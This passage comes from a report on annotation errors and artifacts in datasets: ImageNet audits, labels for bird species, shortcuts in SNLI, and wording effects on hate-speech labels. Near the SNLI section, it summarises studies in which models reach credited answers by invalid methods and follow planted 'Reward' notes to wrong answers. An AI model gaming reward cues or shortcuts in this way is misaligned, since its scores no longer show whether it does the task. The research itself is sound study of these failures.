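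The team had forty workers judge each picture in the rebuilt set and in a sample of the originals. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new pictures, so the attempt to match the two sets had failed. Adjusting for this difference reduced the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty answers per picture still give a noisy estimate, and two ways of correcting for that noise reduced the fall further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The researchers settled on 3.6, give or take 1.5.

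The new workers differed from the earlier ones, which might have affected the comparison, but the original data show the same pattern. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the original answers per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

Their new measurement also shows how much selection frequency depends on the procedure. The team kept the wording and layout but admitted only workers with a good record and changed the mix of pictures in each grid. The average selection frequency of ImageNet's own pictures rose from 71% to 85%.

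The remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning to the old test or from some other difference between the pictures. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues) compared models with five people who had trained for the task. On the 590 categories of objects, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the original test and 11% higher on the rebuilt one. Models therefore lost more accuracy on the new pictures than trained people did, so the pictures' difficulty for people cannot fully explain the models' drop.

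### Choosing pictures by their captions

Workers who look at a picture before accepting it can respond to anything in it. A whippet standing in profile will probably get more votes than one asleep under a blanket, although both are whippets. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, investigated this by building a version of ImageNet without anyone looking at the pictures. They selected images from LAION, a collection of 400 million web images with accompanying text, using only the text. The text had to contain the category's name and be close in meaning to its WordNet definition, which separated pumas from Puma shoes. The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

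Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. In almost two-thirds of the categories, LAIONet's pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and the models did worse in categories where this difference was larger. Shirali and Hardt argue that a short caption carries little information about pose, lighting or background, so pictures chosen by caption remain about as varied in these respects as pictures on the web, while choosing by eye favours typical views.

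The three test sets built by Recht and colleagues support this, because they came from the same candidates and differed mainly in how strongly workers had to agree. As the average share of workers who selected each picture rose, the pictures within a category became more alike, and the sets resembled ImageNet more and LAIONet less. Shirali and Hardt also looked up the original Flickr text for a third of ImageNet's pictures and used it to find LAION images with very similar text. Those images were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the categories.

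The workers may not be responsible for the whole effect, since the search engines could also have favoured typical pictures. LAION's makers had also selected partly by image, using CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to discard pairs that didn't match. CLIP was only 2 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. This suggests that wrong captions do not explain the fall, although CLIP may have had an advantage from its use in choosing the pictures.

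### Categories for people

WordNet also contains thousands of words for people, and ImageNet's makers treated them like any other nouns. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li, who had helped to create ImageNet, examined all 2,832 of its categories for people. Twelve graduate students flagged every category that was offensive, such as a slur, or that could cause offence if misapplied, such as a religion or sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593, which contained 600,040 images.

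Online workers then rated how easily each of the other 1,239 categories brought a picture to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored at least 4. "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The ratings are imperfect because some categories are easier to imagine than to recognise in a photograph. "Daughter" scored 5, but the only sign of it in a photograph is that the person is female.

Yang and colleagues give several reasons why workers had accepted pictures for categories that can't be recognized by sight. People are inclined to answer yes when asked whether a picture contains something. With thousands of candidates, a few pictures will get enough yes votes to be accepted even in such a category. And search engines return the most distinctive pictures, so a search for Bahamians brings up people in traditional costume.

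A model can learn such categories very well. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories for people, and it reached 89% accuracy on "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts, which some workers had accepted, apparently without reading the definition. The classifier only had to recognise the artefacts' distinctive colours and shapes. Testing on held-out pictures could not reveal the problem because their labels contained the same mistake.

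The ImageNet team released a version in 2021 without the flagged and non-visual categories, but many developers kept using the old one. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models in a popular online library and found 24 trained on the 2011 version and only one on the 2021 version, although 20 of the models were newer than the revision. The competition's 1,000 categories include only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Luccioni and Crawford also argue that a dataset should not sort human identities into fixed categories by appearance, however carefully someone filters the list.

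### What the newest audit found

Several teams have relabelled the validation set since 2020. The most thorough attempt is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 pictures, drew a box around each object and named it. They worked on groups of related categories, so they knew the likely alternatives, and they could see suggestions from models.

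About 12% of the recorded labels were wrong. The annotators found no object from any of the 1,000 categories in 1,886 pictures, and only objects from categories other than the recorded one in another 4,150. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", while others involve animals that only a specialist could tell apart. The 99.7% precision reported in 2009 was measured on a different sample of categories, so it isn't directly comparable. Still, checkers who confirm a proposed label can easily miss mistakes that show up when people have to name the object themselves.

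A third of the pictures (33.3%) contained objects from more than one category. Earlier relabelling projects had found between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their original instruction to label every object. They later dropped that instruction because annotators were zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The final rule was to label whatever stands out at first sight. They also had to decide questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The audit may also be biased, because all the annotators were European and the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

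Scoring against the corrected labels raised the accuracy of chat models that can read images by 5 to 6 points. GPT-5.4 went from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, the most accurate model in the comparison, was trained on ImageNet's labels and gained only 0.05 points. To score almost the same on both sets of labels, it must have given the original label for at least a third of the 4,150 pictures that the annotators found mislabelled. Lookalike species could explain part of this, but the training pictures came from the same kind of search and vote, so EVA-02 could also have learned the same mistakes from them.

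Label errors are more concentrated in test sets made from pictures that models get wrong. If 8% of labels are wrong, and a model disagrees with 60% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones, about half of its apparent failures are labelling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of this kind, are wrong, or 44% after allowing for errors that the audit's AI judges missed.

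Volkov and colleagues also estimate that, of the 10,000 labels in the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, at least 436 more are wrong than ImageNet's error rate would predict. If so, labelling errors could account for some of the unexplained fall in accuracy. But the estimate assumes that models are equally reliable on the old and new pictures, which is the point in dispute.

Despite these corrections, accuracy on ImageNet's validation set is still the most commonly reported measure in image recognition, and researchers mostly calculate it with the labels from 2012. Developers also use the larger dataset to pretrain vision models before adapting them to other tasks. Researchers have recently started using ImageNet to test chat models too. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 of the categories to do this. Tests that use the original labels understate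 how well a chat model recognises objects, because they also measure how often the model agrees with an old image search.

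## Bird species datasets: experts, volunteers and paid crowds compared

Labelling birds by species takes knowledge that most annotators lack. An experienced birdwatcher can often tell from a photograph whether a small brown bird is a chipping sparrow, but most other people cannot. Unlike whether a roast chicken counts as a bird, which depends on how people use the word, a bird's species is a fact about the animal. Novices who agree on a name may therefore have made the same mistake, perhaps because they all chose the species they had heard of.

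In *VIsipedia*, a talk on teaching machines to recognise fine categories, Perona (2019) showed two kinds of chickadee that differ by little more than a slightly whiter wing. He said a program that answers "bird" is useless to him, because he already knows it's a bird and wants to know which kind.

### Birdwatchers against paid workers

NABirds is a set of 48,562 photographs of North American birds. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues built it with the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and describe the process in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (2015). Birdwatchers supplied the photographs, and the Lab's ornithologists sorted them with a tool that let them revise the list of categories as they went. They split a species into several categories where its sexes, ages or plumages look different, so the 400 species listed on the Lab's *NABirds Dataset* page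 became 555 categories. Volunteers and Mechanical Turk workers then marked 11 body parts on each bird.

The researchers also gave volunteers and paid workers the same species quiz. Each question showed one bird and offered 37 possible answers for sparrows or 32 for shorebirds, with example photographs of every option. The volunteers, recruited through eBird's Facebook page, took about 8 seconds per picture and the paid workers about 19. The paid workers made two to four times as many errors. A single volunteer was more accurate than ten paid workers voting together, whose combined answer was wrong for over 30% of the pictures. The quiz did not compare professional ornithologists with either group.

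The paid workers marked body parts as accurately as the volunteers did, and faster. Finding a beak takes no special knowledge, so the gap in the species quiz probably reflects knowledge more than effort. The volunteers worked for free, although researchers must spend time building ties with a community before it will help them. Interest in the quiz surged when it appeared on Facebook, then quickly faded. Even so, the team thought volunteers could label about 100,000 bird pictures in roughly a week.

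### How much the wrong labels mattered

CUB-200-2011, an older dataset of 200 bird species with about 60 pictures each, was built from Flickr search results filtered by Mechanical Turk workers. Experts from the Lab checked all of it and found 494 wrong labels (4.4%). About half of those pictures showed a bird from outside the 200 species. In nine of ImageNet's bird categories, the experts found 633 wrong pictures among 11,692 training images (5.4%). Of these, 260 were in the category "kite", where they made up a fifth of the pictures.

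The error rate was only 4.4%, even though the workers did so badly in the quiz, because they only had to confirm a name and about 84% of the Flickr results for a species were right before anyone checked them. Much of the knowledge in CUB therefore came from the photographers who had named their own pictures. The filtering also threw out 11.6% of the correct pictures, which tended to be the difficult ones.

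Van Horn and colleagues then measured the harm to classifiers. They asked experts to label every Flickr result for 40 of the species, trained the same type of classifier on different selections of these pictures, and tested each version against expert labels.

| Training pictures | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All search results, unfiltered | 6,475 | 78% |
| At least 3 worker votes | 5,002 | 77% |
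| At least 4 worker votes | 3,410 | 75% |
| At least 5 worker votes | 1,277 | 68% |
| Chosen by experts | 5,257 | 78% |

The unfiltered results worked as well as the experts' selection, although 19% of them were wrong. The strictest vote produced the worst classifier, probably because it left so few pictures. When the researchers cut a training set to a quarter of its size at random, accuracy also fell to about 68%.

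In another experiment, the researchers randomly swapped labels in NABirds. Corrupting 5% or 15% of the training labels raised the error rate by much less than 5 or 15 points. Corrupting the test labels as well made accuracy look significantly worse, because some correct answers were then marked wrong. Bad training labels added about as many points of error to a more accurate classifier as to a weaker one, so they accounted for a larger share of the more accurate classifier's errors. Today's classifiers make far fewer errors than either, so they may benefit more from clean labels.

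A classifier can tolerate wrong labels as long as the right name stays the most common one. If 81% of the pictures that look like a certain sparrow carry the right name, the classifier would ideally give that name a probability of 0.81, which is still higher than any other. This no longer works when most of a category's labels are wrong in the same way.

### Wild animals in ImageNet

For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists to check the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 wild-animal categories. All had at least graduate-level training in the animals they judged. Two postdoctoral researchers and a zookeeper, for example, checked the primates. The specialists judged whether each label matched the animal, with "maybe" as an option, and whether each category was clearly defined. For most groups of animals, two or three specialists worked independently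 and the majority decided, with ties counted as correct labels. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.72. They earned roughly $50 an hour, and the audit cost nearly $10,000.

They found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 categories at least half of the pictures were wrong. In many cases, the mistake is easy to understand:

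- Of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", a rare wild species, 48 were wrong, and almost all of those showed pet ferrets.
- 92% of the "kit fox" pictures were wrong. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" is also the word for any young fox, and the pictures showed the young of other species.
- 90% of the "goldfinch" pictures were wrong. ImageNet's definition refers to a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia, and most of the wrong pictures showed the American goldfinch.

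Most non-specialists would make these mistakes, and the image search results probably already contained them. If the training pictures contain the same errors, a classifier learns to label a pet ferret as a black-footed ferret and scores well for doing so.

Even specialists could not settle every label. The two bird specialists could name the exact species in 86.8% of the bird pictures, and many of the rest did not show the necessary features. The specialists also judged 11.5% of the categories unclear and found that 11.9% overlapped with another, such as "meerkat" and "mongoose", since a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. One entomologist explained that whether a katydid counts as a cricket depends on how broadly the category is defined.

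### Estimating skill without an answer key

If a developer knew which annotators were skilled, their answers could count for more. Measuring skill seems to require correct labels, which are exactly what the developer lacks. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for errors in patient records by estimating the labels and the skills in turn:

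1. Guess the label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as true and estimate each annotator's error rates, meaning how often the annotator gives each answer for each true category.
3. Use the error rates to work out new probabilities for every item's label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Here is step 3 for one picture that shows either species A or species B. One annotator, whose estimated accuracy is 95%, says A. Three novices with an estimated accuracy of 60% say B. If A is true, the expert was right and all three novices were wrong. If B is true, it was the other way round. When both species are equally likely beforehand, the odds of A against B are

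(0.95 × 0.4³) / (0.05 × 0.6³) = 19 / 3.375 ≈ 5.6.

The probability of A is therefore 19 / (19 + 3.375), or about 85%, while a majority vote would return B. When step 2 is repeated, this picture counts as 0.85 of a correct answer for the expert and 0.15 for each novice, which slightly changes their estimated accuracies for the next round.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the annotators' errors are independent for a given true species. If the three novices all copied the name from the same website, their answers carry no more information than one, and the odds should be 19 to 1.5 in favour of A, or 93%. The formula's error grows with the number of novices who copy. With eight, it favours B by 25.6 to 19, although the extra answers add no evidence.

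Shared errors also distort the estimates of skill. Suppose nine novices and one zoologist check pictures of ferrets, and the novices accept every pet ferret as a black-footed ferret. The majority labels are wrong from the start, so the novices appear highly accurate and the zoologist incompetent. The next round gives the zoologist even less weight. A few pictures with known answers, or other evidence of who is an expert, could prevent this.

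### Four votes, two answers

On iNaturalist, people post photographs of wild plants and animals, and other users identify them. Everyone's vote has the same weight. The site generally picks the most specific name that more than two-thirds of identifiers support, according to its help page *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?*, updated in January 2026. If one person says kingsnake and another says rattlesnake, the site uses "snakes". The rule slightly favours dissenters because the site has found that they are often right.

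Pl@ntNet, a similar service for plants, gives experienced users more weight. The full Dawid–Skene method was impractical because it needs a table of every possible confusion between species for each user. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, calculated that this would require about 10¹⁴ numbers for 11,425 species and 823,251 users. Weighting people by how often they agree with others would have given botanists less weight than the average user, because few people record or recognise rare species.

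Pl@ntNet instead counts the number n of different species that a user has identified correctly, according to the current labels. Species in the user's own observations count ten times as much as those identified in other people's. The user's weight is

w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74.

The site then recalculates the labels with the new weights and repeats the process. It accepts a label if the votes for it have a total weight of at least 2 and make up at least 70% of the weight cast. A newcomer has a weight of 0.74, and someone with eight species can validate an observation alone.

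If a botanist who has identified 100 species labels a plant A and three newcomers label it B, Pl@ntNet gives the botanist's vote a weight of 8.2 and the newcomers' votes a combined weight of 2.2. It therefore accepts A, with 79% of the total weight. iNaturalist would accept B, because three votes out of four are enough there. Pl@ntNet still weights votes by estimated expertise, according to *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (2026). Its votes are not fully independent, because an observation's first label can come from the site's own AI model, and other users then confirm or correct that label.

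Equal votes seem to work well for common species. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reported that 95% of the site's "Research Grade" observations, roughly those with an agreed species and complete details, had the right name. iNaturalist says it asked experienced users to check a random sample and assumed that their new identifications were correct. But several checkers reported receiving observations they had already identified, and the organiser told them to skip these if they stood by their earlier answer. A mistake common among experienced users would therefore have counted as correct.

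The site ran a newer test on 10,000 observations in early 2026. Users discussing its results in the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment* noted that identifications were least reliable for species with 100 or fewer observations on the site.

eBird relies more on local knowledge. Volunteer experts set the highest count they would expect for each species in a region at each time of year, and software flags anything above it for a human reviewer, according to eBird's guide to data quality. Most reports have no photograph. Streby and three anonymous colleagues (2026), in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, tested the system by submitting invented sightings from 196 invented birdwatchers in 2017. eBird accepted all 19,295 sightings that fitted its expectations and 27 of the 93 that fell slightly outside them.

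Streby and colleagues concluded that the database almost entirely reflects eBird's own expectations. Alexander Lin-Moore, in a comment on *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, replied that the system had caught most of the fakes it flagged, as advertised, and that the conclusions went far beyond the data. The invented sightings confirm that an error can enter unchecked if it looks ordinary, so a rare bird mistaken for a common one is more likely to get through than the reverse. They cannot show how often real birdwatchers are wrong.

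This also matters for image recognition, because photographs from eBird help train Merlin, Cornell's bird identification app. A photograph of a rare bird filed under a common bird's name would not trigger the flagging software, so someone has to notice the mistake and report it.

### When the categories change

Even a label that every expert accepts can become outdated. Two essays from Knowing Machines, a research project on the datasets behind AI, argue this about birds. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Sridharan writes that scientists dispute and redraw the boundaries between species, and that NABirds makes these categories look more settled than they are. The dataset labels its 202 pictures of white-throated sparrows either "white-striped" or "tan-striped/immature". The second label wrongly suggests that tan stripes are a sign of youth, because tan-striped birds keep their stripes as they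 age. Both colours occur in males and females, and each bird mates with a bird of the opposite sex and the other colour, so Sridharan describes the species as having four sexes. In *Birds Through A Knowing Glass*, Thorp adds that birds also hybridise, which a list of separate species cannot easily represent.

A species label is right or wrong only relative to a particular list of species, so a dataset's documentation needs to name the list used and when it was used. Labels are still not arbitrary, since no current classification treats a pet ferret as a black-footed ferret.

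A live database can adapt to some changes. When zoologists divided the giraffe into four species, an old identification on iNaturalist moved up to the genus, according to a user who found it during the 2024 accuracy test. The old name could refer to any of the four, so somebody had to look again. Pl@ntNet's researchers had a similar problem with outdated plant names. They replaced names that clearly matched one current species and kept those that could refer to several.

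A fixed dataset such as NABirds keeps its old species names until someone releases a new version, and classifiers trained on it keep them too. If scientists merge two species, a developer can combine the labels, but if they split one, experts have to re-examine every picture of it. For birds that look almost identical, the experts may also need to know where each picture was taken.

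## SNLI: how writing instructions left patterns that models learned

The annotators in the bird and ImageNet studies judged existing pictures. For many language datasets, annotators also write the examples, so their habits shape the examples as well as the labels. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, is a well-studied case. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

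Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, started with captions that an earlier crowd had written for Flickr photographs. They showed each caption, without the photograph, to a Mechanical Turk worker. The worker had to write three new captions: one that was "definitely" true of the photo, one that "might be" true and one that was "definitely" false. The instructions gave sample answers for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

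- True: "There are animals outdoors."
- Possibly true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- False: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

About 2,500 workers contributed to the dataset, which has 570,152 pairs, each with a caption and a new sentence. The label for each pair (entailment, neutral or contradiction) came from the request the worker was answering when they wrote the sentence.

The labels were mostly sound. For a tenth of the pairs, the team asked four more workers to choose a label. At least three of the five people, counting the writer, agreed on 98% of these pairs, and the majority chose the writer's label for 91%. But the workers checked each pair separately, so they could not have noticed that thousands of "false" sentences resembled one another.

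### Quick ways to write a sentence

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the three sentences written for the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The true sentence, that there are at least three people on the dock, leaves out their sex and what they are doing. The possibly true one adds a motive, that the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". The false one adds a negation, that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

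All three sentences are good answers that take little thought. Workers paid by the task have a reason to write quickly, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest, based on the sentences themselves, that many settled on shortcuts like these. For instance, saying that somebody is asleep contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is probably common in false sentences because so many of the photographs show dogs.

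### Answering without the caption

The right label depends on the caption, because "A man is sleeping" is true of some photographs and false of others. But when Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the written sentences without their captions, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, it chose the right label for 67.0% of the test sentences. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same test with a neural network, which scored 69.0%.

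Poliak and colleagues also measured how strongly single words gave the label away. They divided the number of times a word appeared with a label by the number of times it appeared at all:

| Label | Telling words |
|---|---|
| True | instrument (90%), least (90%), touching (83%) |
| Possibly true | tall (93%), competition (88%), because (83%) |
| False | nobody (100%), asleep (91%), sleeping (88%), cat (84%) |

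Even the words that best predicted a label were fairly rare, so the classifiers must have combined many clues, including sentence length. Half of the sentences with at least 12 words were labelled "possibly true", since an invented detail makes a sentence longer, and about half of those with five words or fewer were labelled "true".

These clues also inflated the scores of models that received both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy pairs, which their classifier got right from one sentence alone, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. The models had still learned something about the task, because a model that relied only on the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero on the hard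 pairs.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six of them sentence-only classifiers did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write sentences. The classifier did no better than guessing the most common label on a third dataset, also made from Flickr captions, in which the sentences were shortened versions of existing captions and people only judged them. This suggests that the writing task produced the clues, but the third dataset had only 10,000 examples, which gave the classifier much less to learn from. Some datasets for which nobody was asked to write sentences also had clues, though not all of these were flaws. In one, the classifier learned that experts are sentient and a campaign is not, which is knowledge about the world.

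### Personal habits and shared ones

Some of these patterns could come from a few prolific workers with favourite phrases. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such habits in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A language model trained to identify the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers from their text scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

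Models also came to depend on these habits. Geva and colleagues held back all the OpenBookQA questions by five of the less prolific writers, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the ones they had held back. They did this for five different groups of writers. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when they held back the same number of questions at random.

The researchers tested whether those writers had asked harder questions by holding back one prolific writer at a time, then moving 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in both question sets, so the model had done worse because it hadn't seen the writer's style. In MultiNLI the same step made little difference. SNLI used almost the same writing task as MultiNLI and had several times as many writers, so personal habits probably explain little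 of the patterns that the sentence-only classifiers used in SNLI.

Habits that many writers share are harder to remove. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out their effect in a simplified model with two labels. Suppose that "nobody" would appear equally often in true and false sentences if people had no habits. But whenever writers think of a true sentence with "nobody" in it, they discard it with probability r and think of another. The share of "nobody" sentences that are false is then

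½ / [½ + ½(1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r),

which is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9. The size of the dataset is not in the formula, so collecting more sentences in the same way does not help. It even makes faint clues more reliable. If a word goes with one of SNLI's three labels 40% of the time instead of 33%, this could easily be chance in 100 sentences (1.4 standard errors) but not in 10,000 (14 standard errors).

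### Patterns in the instructions

The sample answers in SNLI's instructions contain several of the patterns that later revealed the labels. "There are animals outdoors" includes two of the words most typical of true sentences and leaves out the number of dogs. "To catch a stick" is an invented purpose, like providing for a family. Gururangan and colleagues think that these samples primed the workers. The samples cannot explain every pattern, since none mentions cats or sleep, and their author may have thought of the same easy answers that the workers would have found anyway.

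In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this in 14 other datasets, most of them collections of questions written by crowd workers. For each dataset, they looked for the most common word pattern among the examples in the instructions. On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the items that workers then wrote. For a dataset about the duration of events, all three examples began with "how long", as did 88% of the collected questions.

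"How long" is also a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students in language processing write questions with and without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68% of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% without. In a task about working out whom a text refers to, the examples raised the share of questions using "What is the name" from 8% to 32%. The sample was small and specialised, but the differences are large. The examples seem to have strengthened an existing habit of writing "how long" and largely created the habit of writing "What is the name".

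Models trained only on questions with the dominant pattern often did badly on others. On DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, the score fell from 75.7 on questions such as "How many yards...?" to 31.8 on the rest. When the training set included both kinds, the gap disappeared for DROP and shrank for most of the other datasets.

### Filtering and balancing

If the clues are known, developers can try to remove them. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used a method that does not require anyone to list the clues beforehand:

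1. Convert each pair of sentences into numbers with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and test each on the remainder.
3. Remove the pairs that these classifiers most often get right, then repeat from step 2.

Strict filtering cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, with these effects on accuracy:

| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
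|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with both sentences | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa with the written sentence only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set was not the main reason for the fall, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 pairs. Models trained on data from a milder filter also did better on some new tests. Accuracy rose from 28% to 46% on one set of pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, but barely changed on several other tests.

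Filtering left many clues in place, since 48.5% is still well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing at random among three labels. People's scores fell too, so the filter probably removed some pairs that were easy for reasons other than these clues.

Filtering can also create new clues. Suppose that 84 of 100 sentences containing "no" are false and that a filter removes all 84. The other 16 are all true or possibly true, so "no" now rules out "false". Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance each clue across the labels, but *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows the limits of this with four invented reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misread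 "not very good". Balancing the pairs of words as well would mean labelling "very good" negative half the time, which would leave the model nothing to learn.

Another approach keeps the data but gives less weight in training to items that are easy for a sentence-only classifier. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), this lowered a measure of the model's reliance on such patterns only from 49.85% to 45.00%.

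### Do current models still take shortcuts?

Most of these results concern earlier models that were trained on one dataset and tested on examples from the same source, whereas today's chat models learn from far more varied text. Newer datasets may also be cleaner. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two models with 27 billion parameters scored 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected from guessing. This is a weaker check than training a classifier on the dataset's own sentences, which is how researchers found SNLI's clues.

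Inference datasets written by language models instead of people also contain clues that give away the labels, according to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025). One clue is the word "There" at the start of true sentences, which the models may have copied from an example in their prompt.

Current models also take other kinds of shortcut. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* that 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited to leading models on difficult science questions came from invalid methods, such as guessing or trying out numbers. These shortcuts need not involve any habit of the people who wrote the questions.

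*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) reports the closest recent parallel to SNLI. Jia and Wu trained three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA. Every training answer was correct, but each option also had a note beside it, "(Reward: 5)" for the right option and "(Reward: 0)" for the others. Solving the question and following the note therefore always led to the same answer, so the labels did not favour either method.

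Jia and Wu then moved the high reward to a wrong option, and the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Versions trained without notes chose it on only 12% to 16% of questions. Replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" throughout made no real difference, nor did telling two of the models to ignore the note. When the questions had no notes, the models still answered 72% to 78% of them correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

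The effect depended on how reliable the note was. On school science questions, one model followed a misleading note 5% of the time if the note had been right for half of the training questions, and 95% of the time if it had always been right. On maths questions, most of the rise came as the note's accuracy went from roughly 80% to 100%. Some of SNLI's telling words are that reliable, but each appears in only a small share of sentences, so the experiment is an extreme version of the same problem.

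Training may not have created the whole effect. A version of one model trained only on general instructions, without notes, already followed misleading notes 60% of the time. Learning to answer the questions without notes may suppress this tendency, while learning with reliable notes leaves it in place or strengthens it. The notes were also artificial, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones. Real training data can include quality ratings and scores from reward models, but Jia and Wu did not measure how often these give the answer away.

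## Hate speech: the same tweets labelled through five versions of a questionnaire

SNLI's instructions influenced what people wrote, but survey researchers have known since at least 1941 that a question can also influence people who only have to pick an answer. That year, Donald Rugg reported asking half of a sample of Americans "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half the same question with "forbid" instead of "allow". Refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it, yet 75% would not allow such speeches and only 54% would forbid them. Frankovic suggests in *Forbid Or Allow?* that "forbid" sounds harsher, that "allow" can imply approval, and that people without strong opinions endorse neither.

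Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) note in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that the difference appeared again in 36 repetitions across ten countries. Other wording effects are less general. In a 1974 American survey, 65.8% of people said they would let someone make a speech against religion, compared with 71.7% when the question mentioned "the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues tested both versions on 23,370 people in 11 countries, and mentioning freedom raised support in only five of them. They think it raises support only where people value freedom especially highly.

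The order of questions matters too. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit reporters from communist countries when asked this first. The figure was 73% among those who had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) explains that an earlier question can change which beliefs and feelings come to mind.

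Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) say in *Annotation Sensitivity* that questions of opinion are more sensitive to such changes than questions of fact. They cite Schnell and Kreuter's *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, which measured the influence of interviewers rather than wording. It suggests that people are easier to influence on subjects where they have no settled view.

People also save effort by settling for an answer that is good enough, which *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) calls satisficing. They may search their memory less thoroughly, or skip the thinking and pick any answer that looks reasonable. Annotators who judge dozens of tweets in a row have plenty of reason to do the same.

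### Two questions in five arrangements

Kern and colleagues tested whether such effects carry over to models trained on people's answers. From an existing collection of about 25,000 English-language tweets, they selected 3,000 to include both tweets that earlier annotators had agreed about and tweets they had disagreed about. In late 2022, they recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task.

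Every annotator read the same tutorial. It defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. It defined offensive language as language that some people find highly offensive but that falls short of hate speech. Each person then judged up to 50 tweets, and three people judged each tweet in each version, which produced 44,900 pairs of answers.

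| Version | Arrangement | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels and "neither" on one screen; choose all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all of them | 54.4% | 33.5% |
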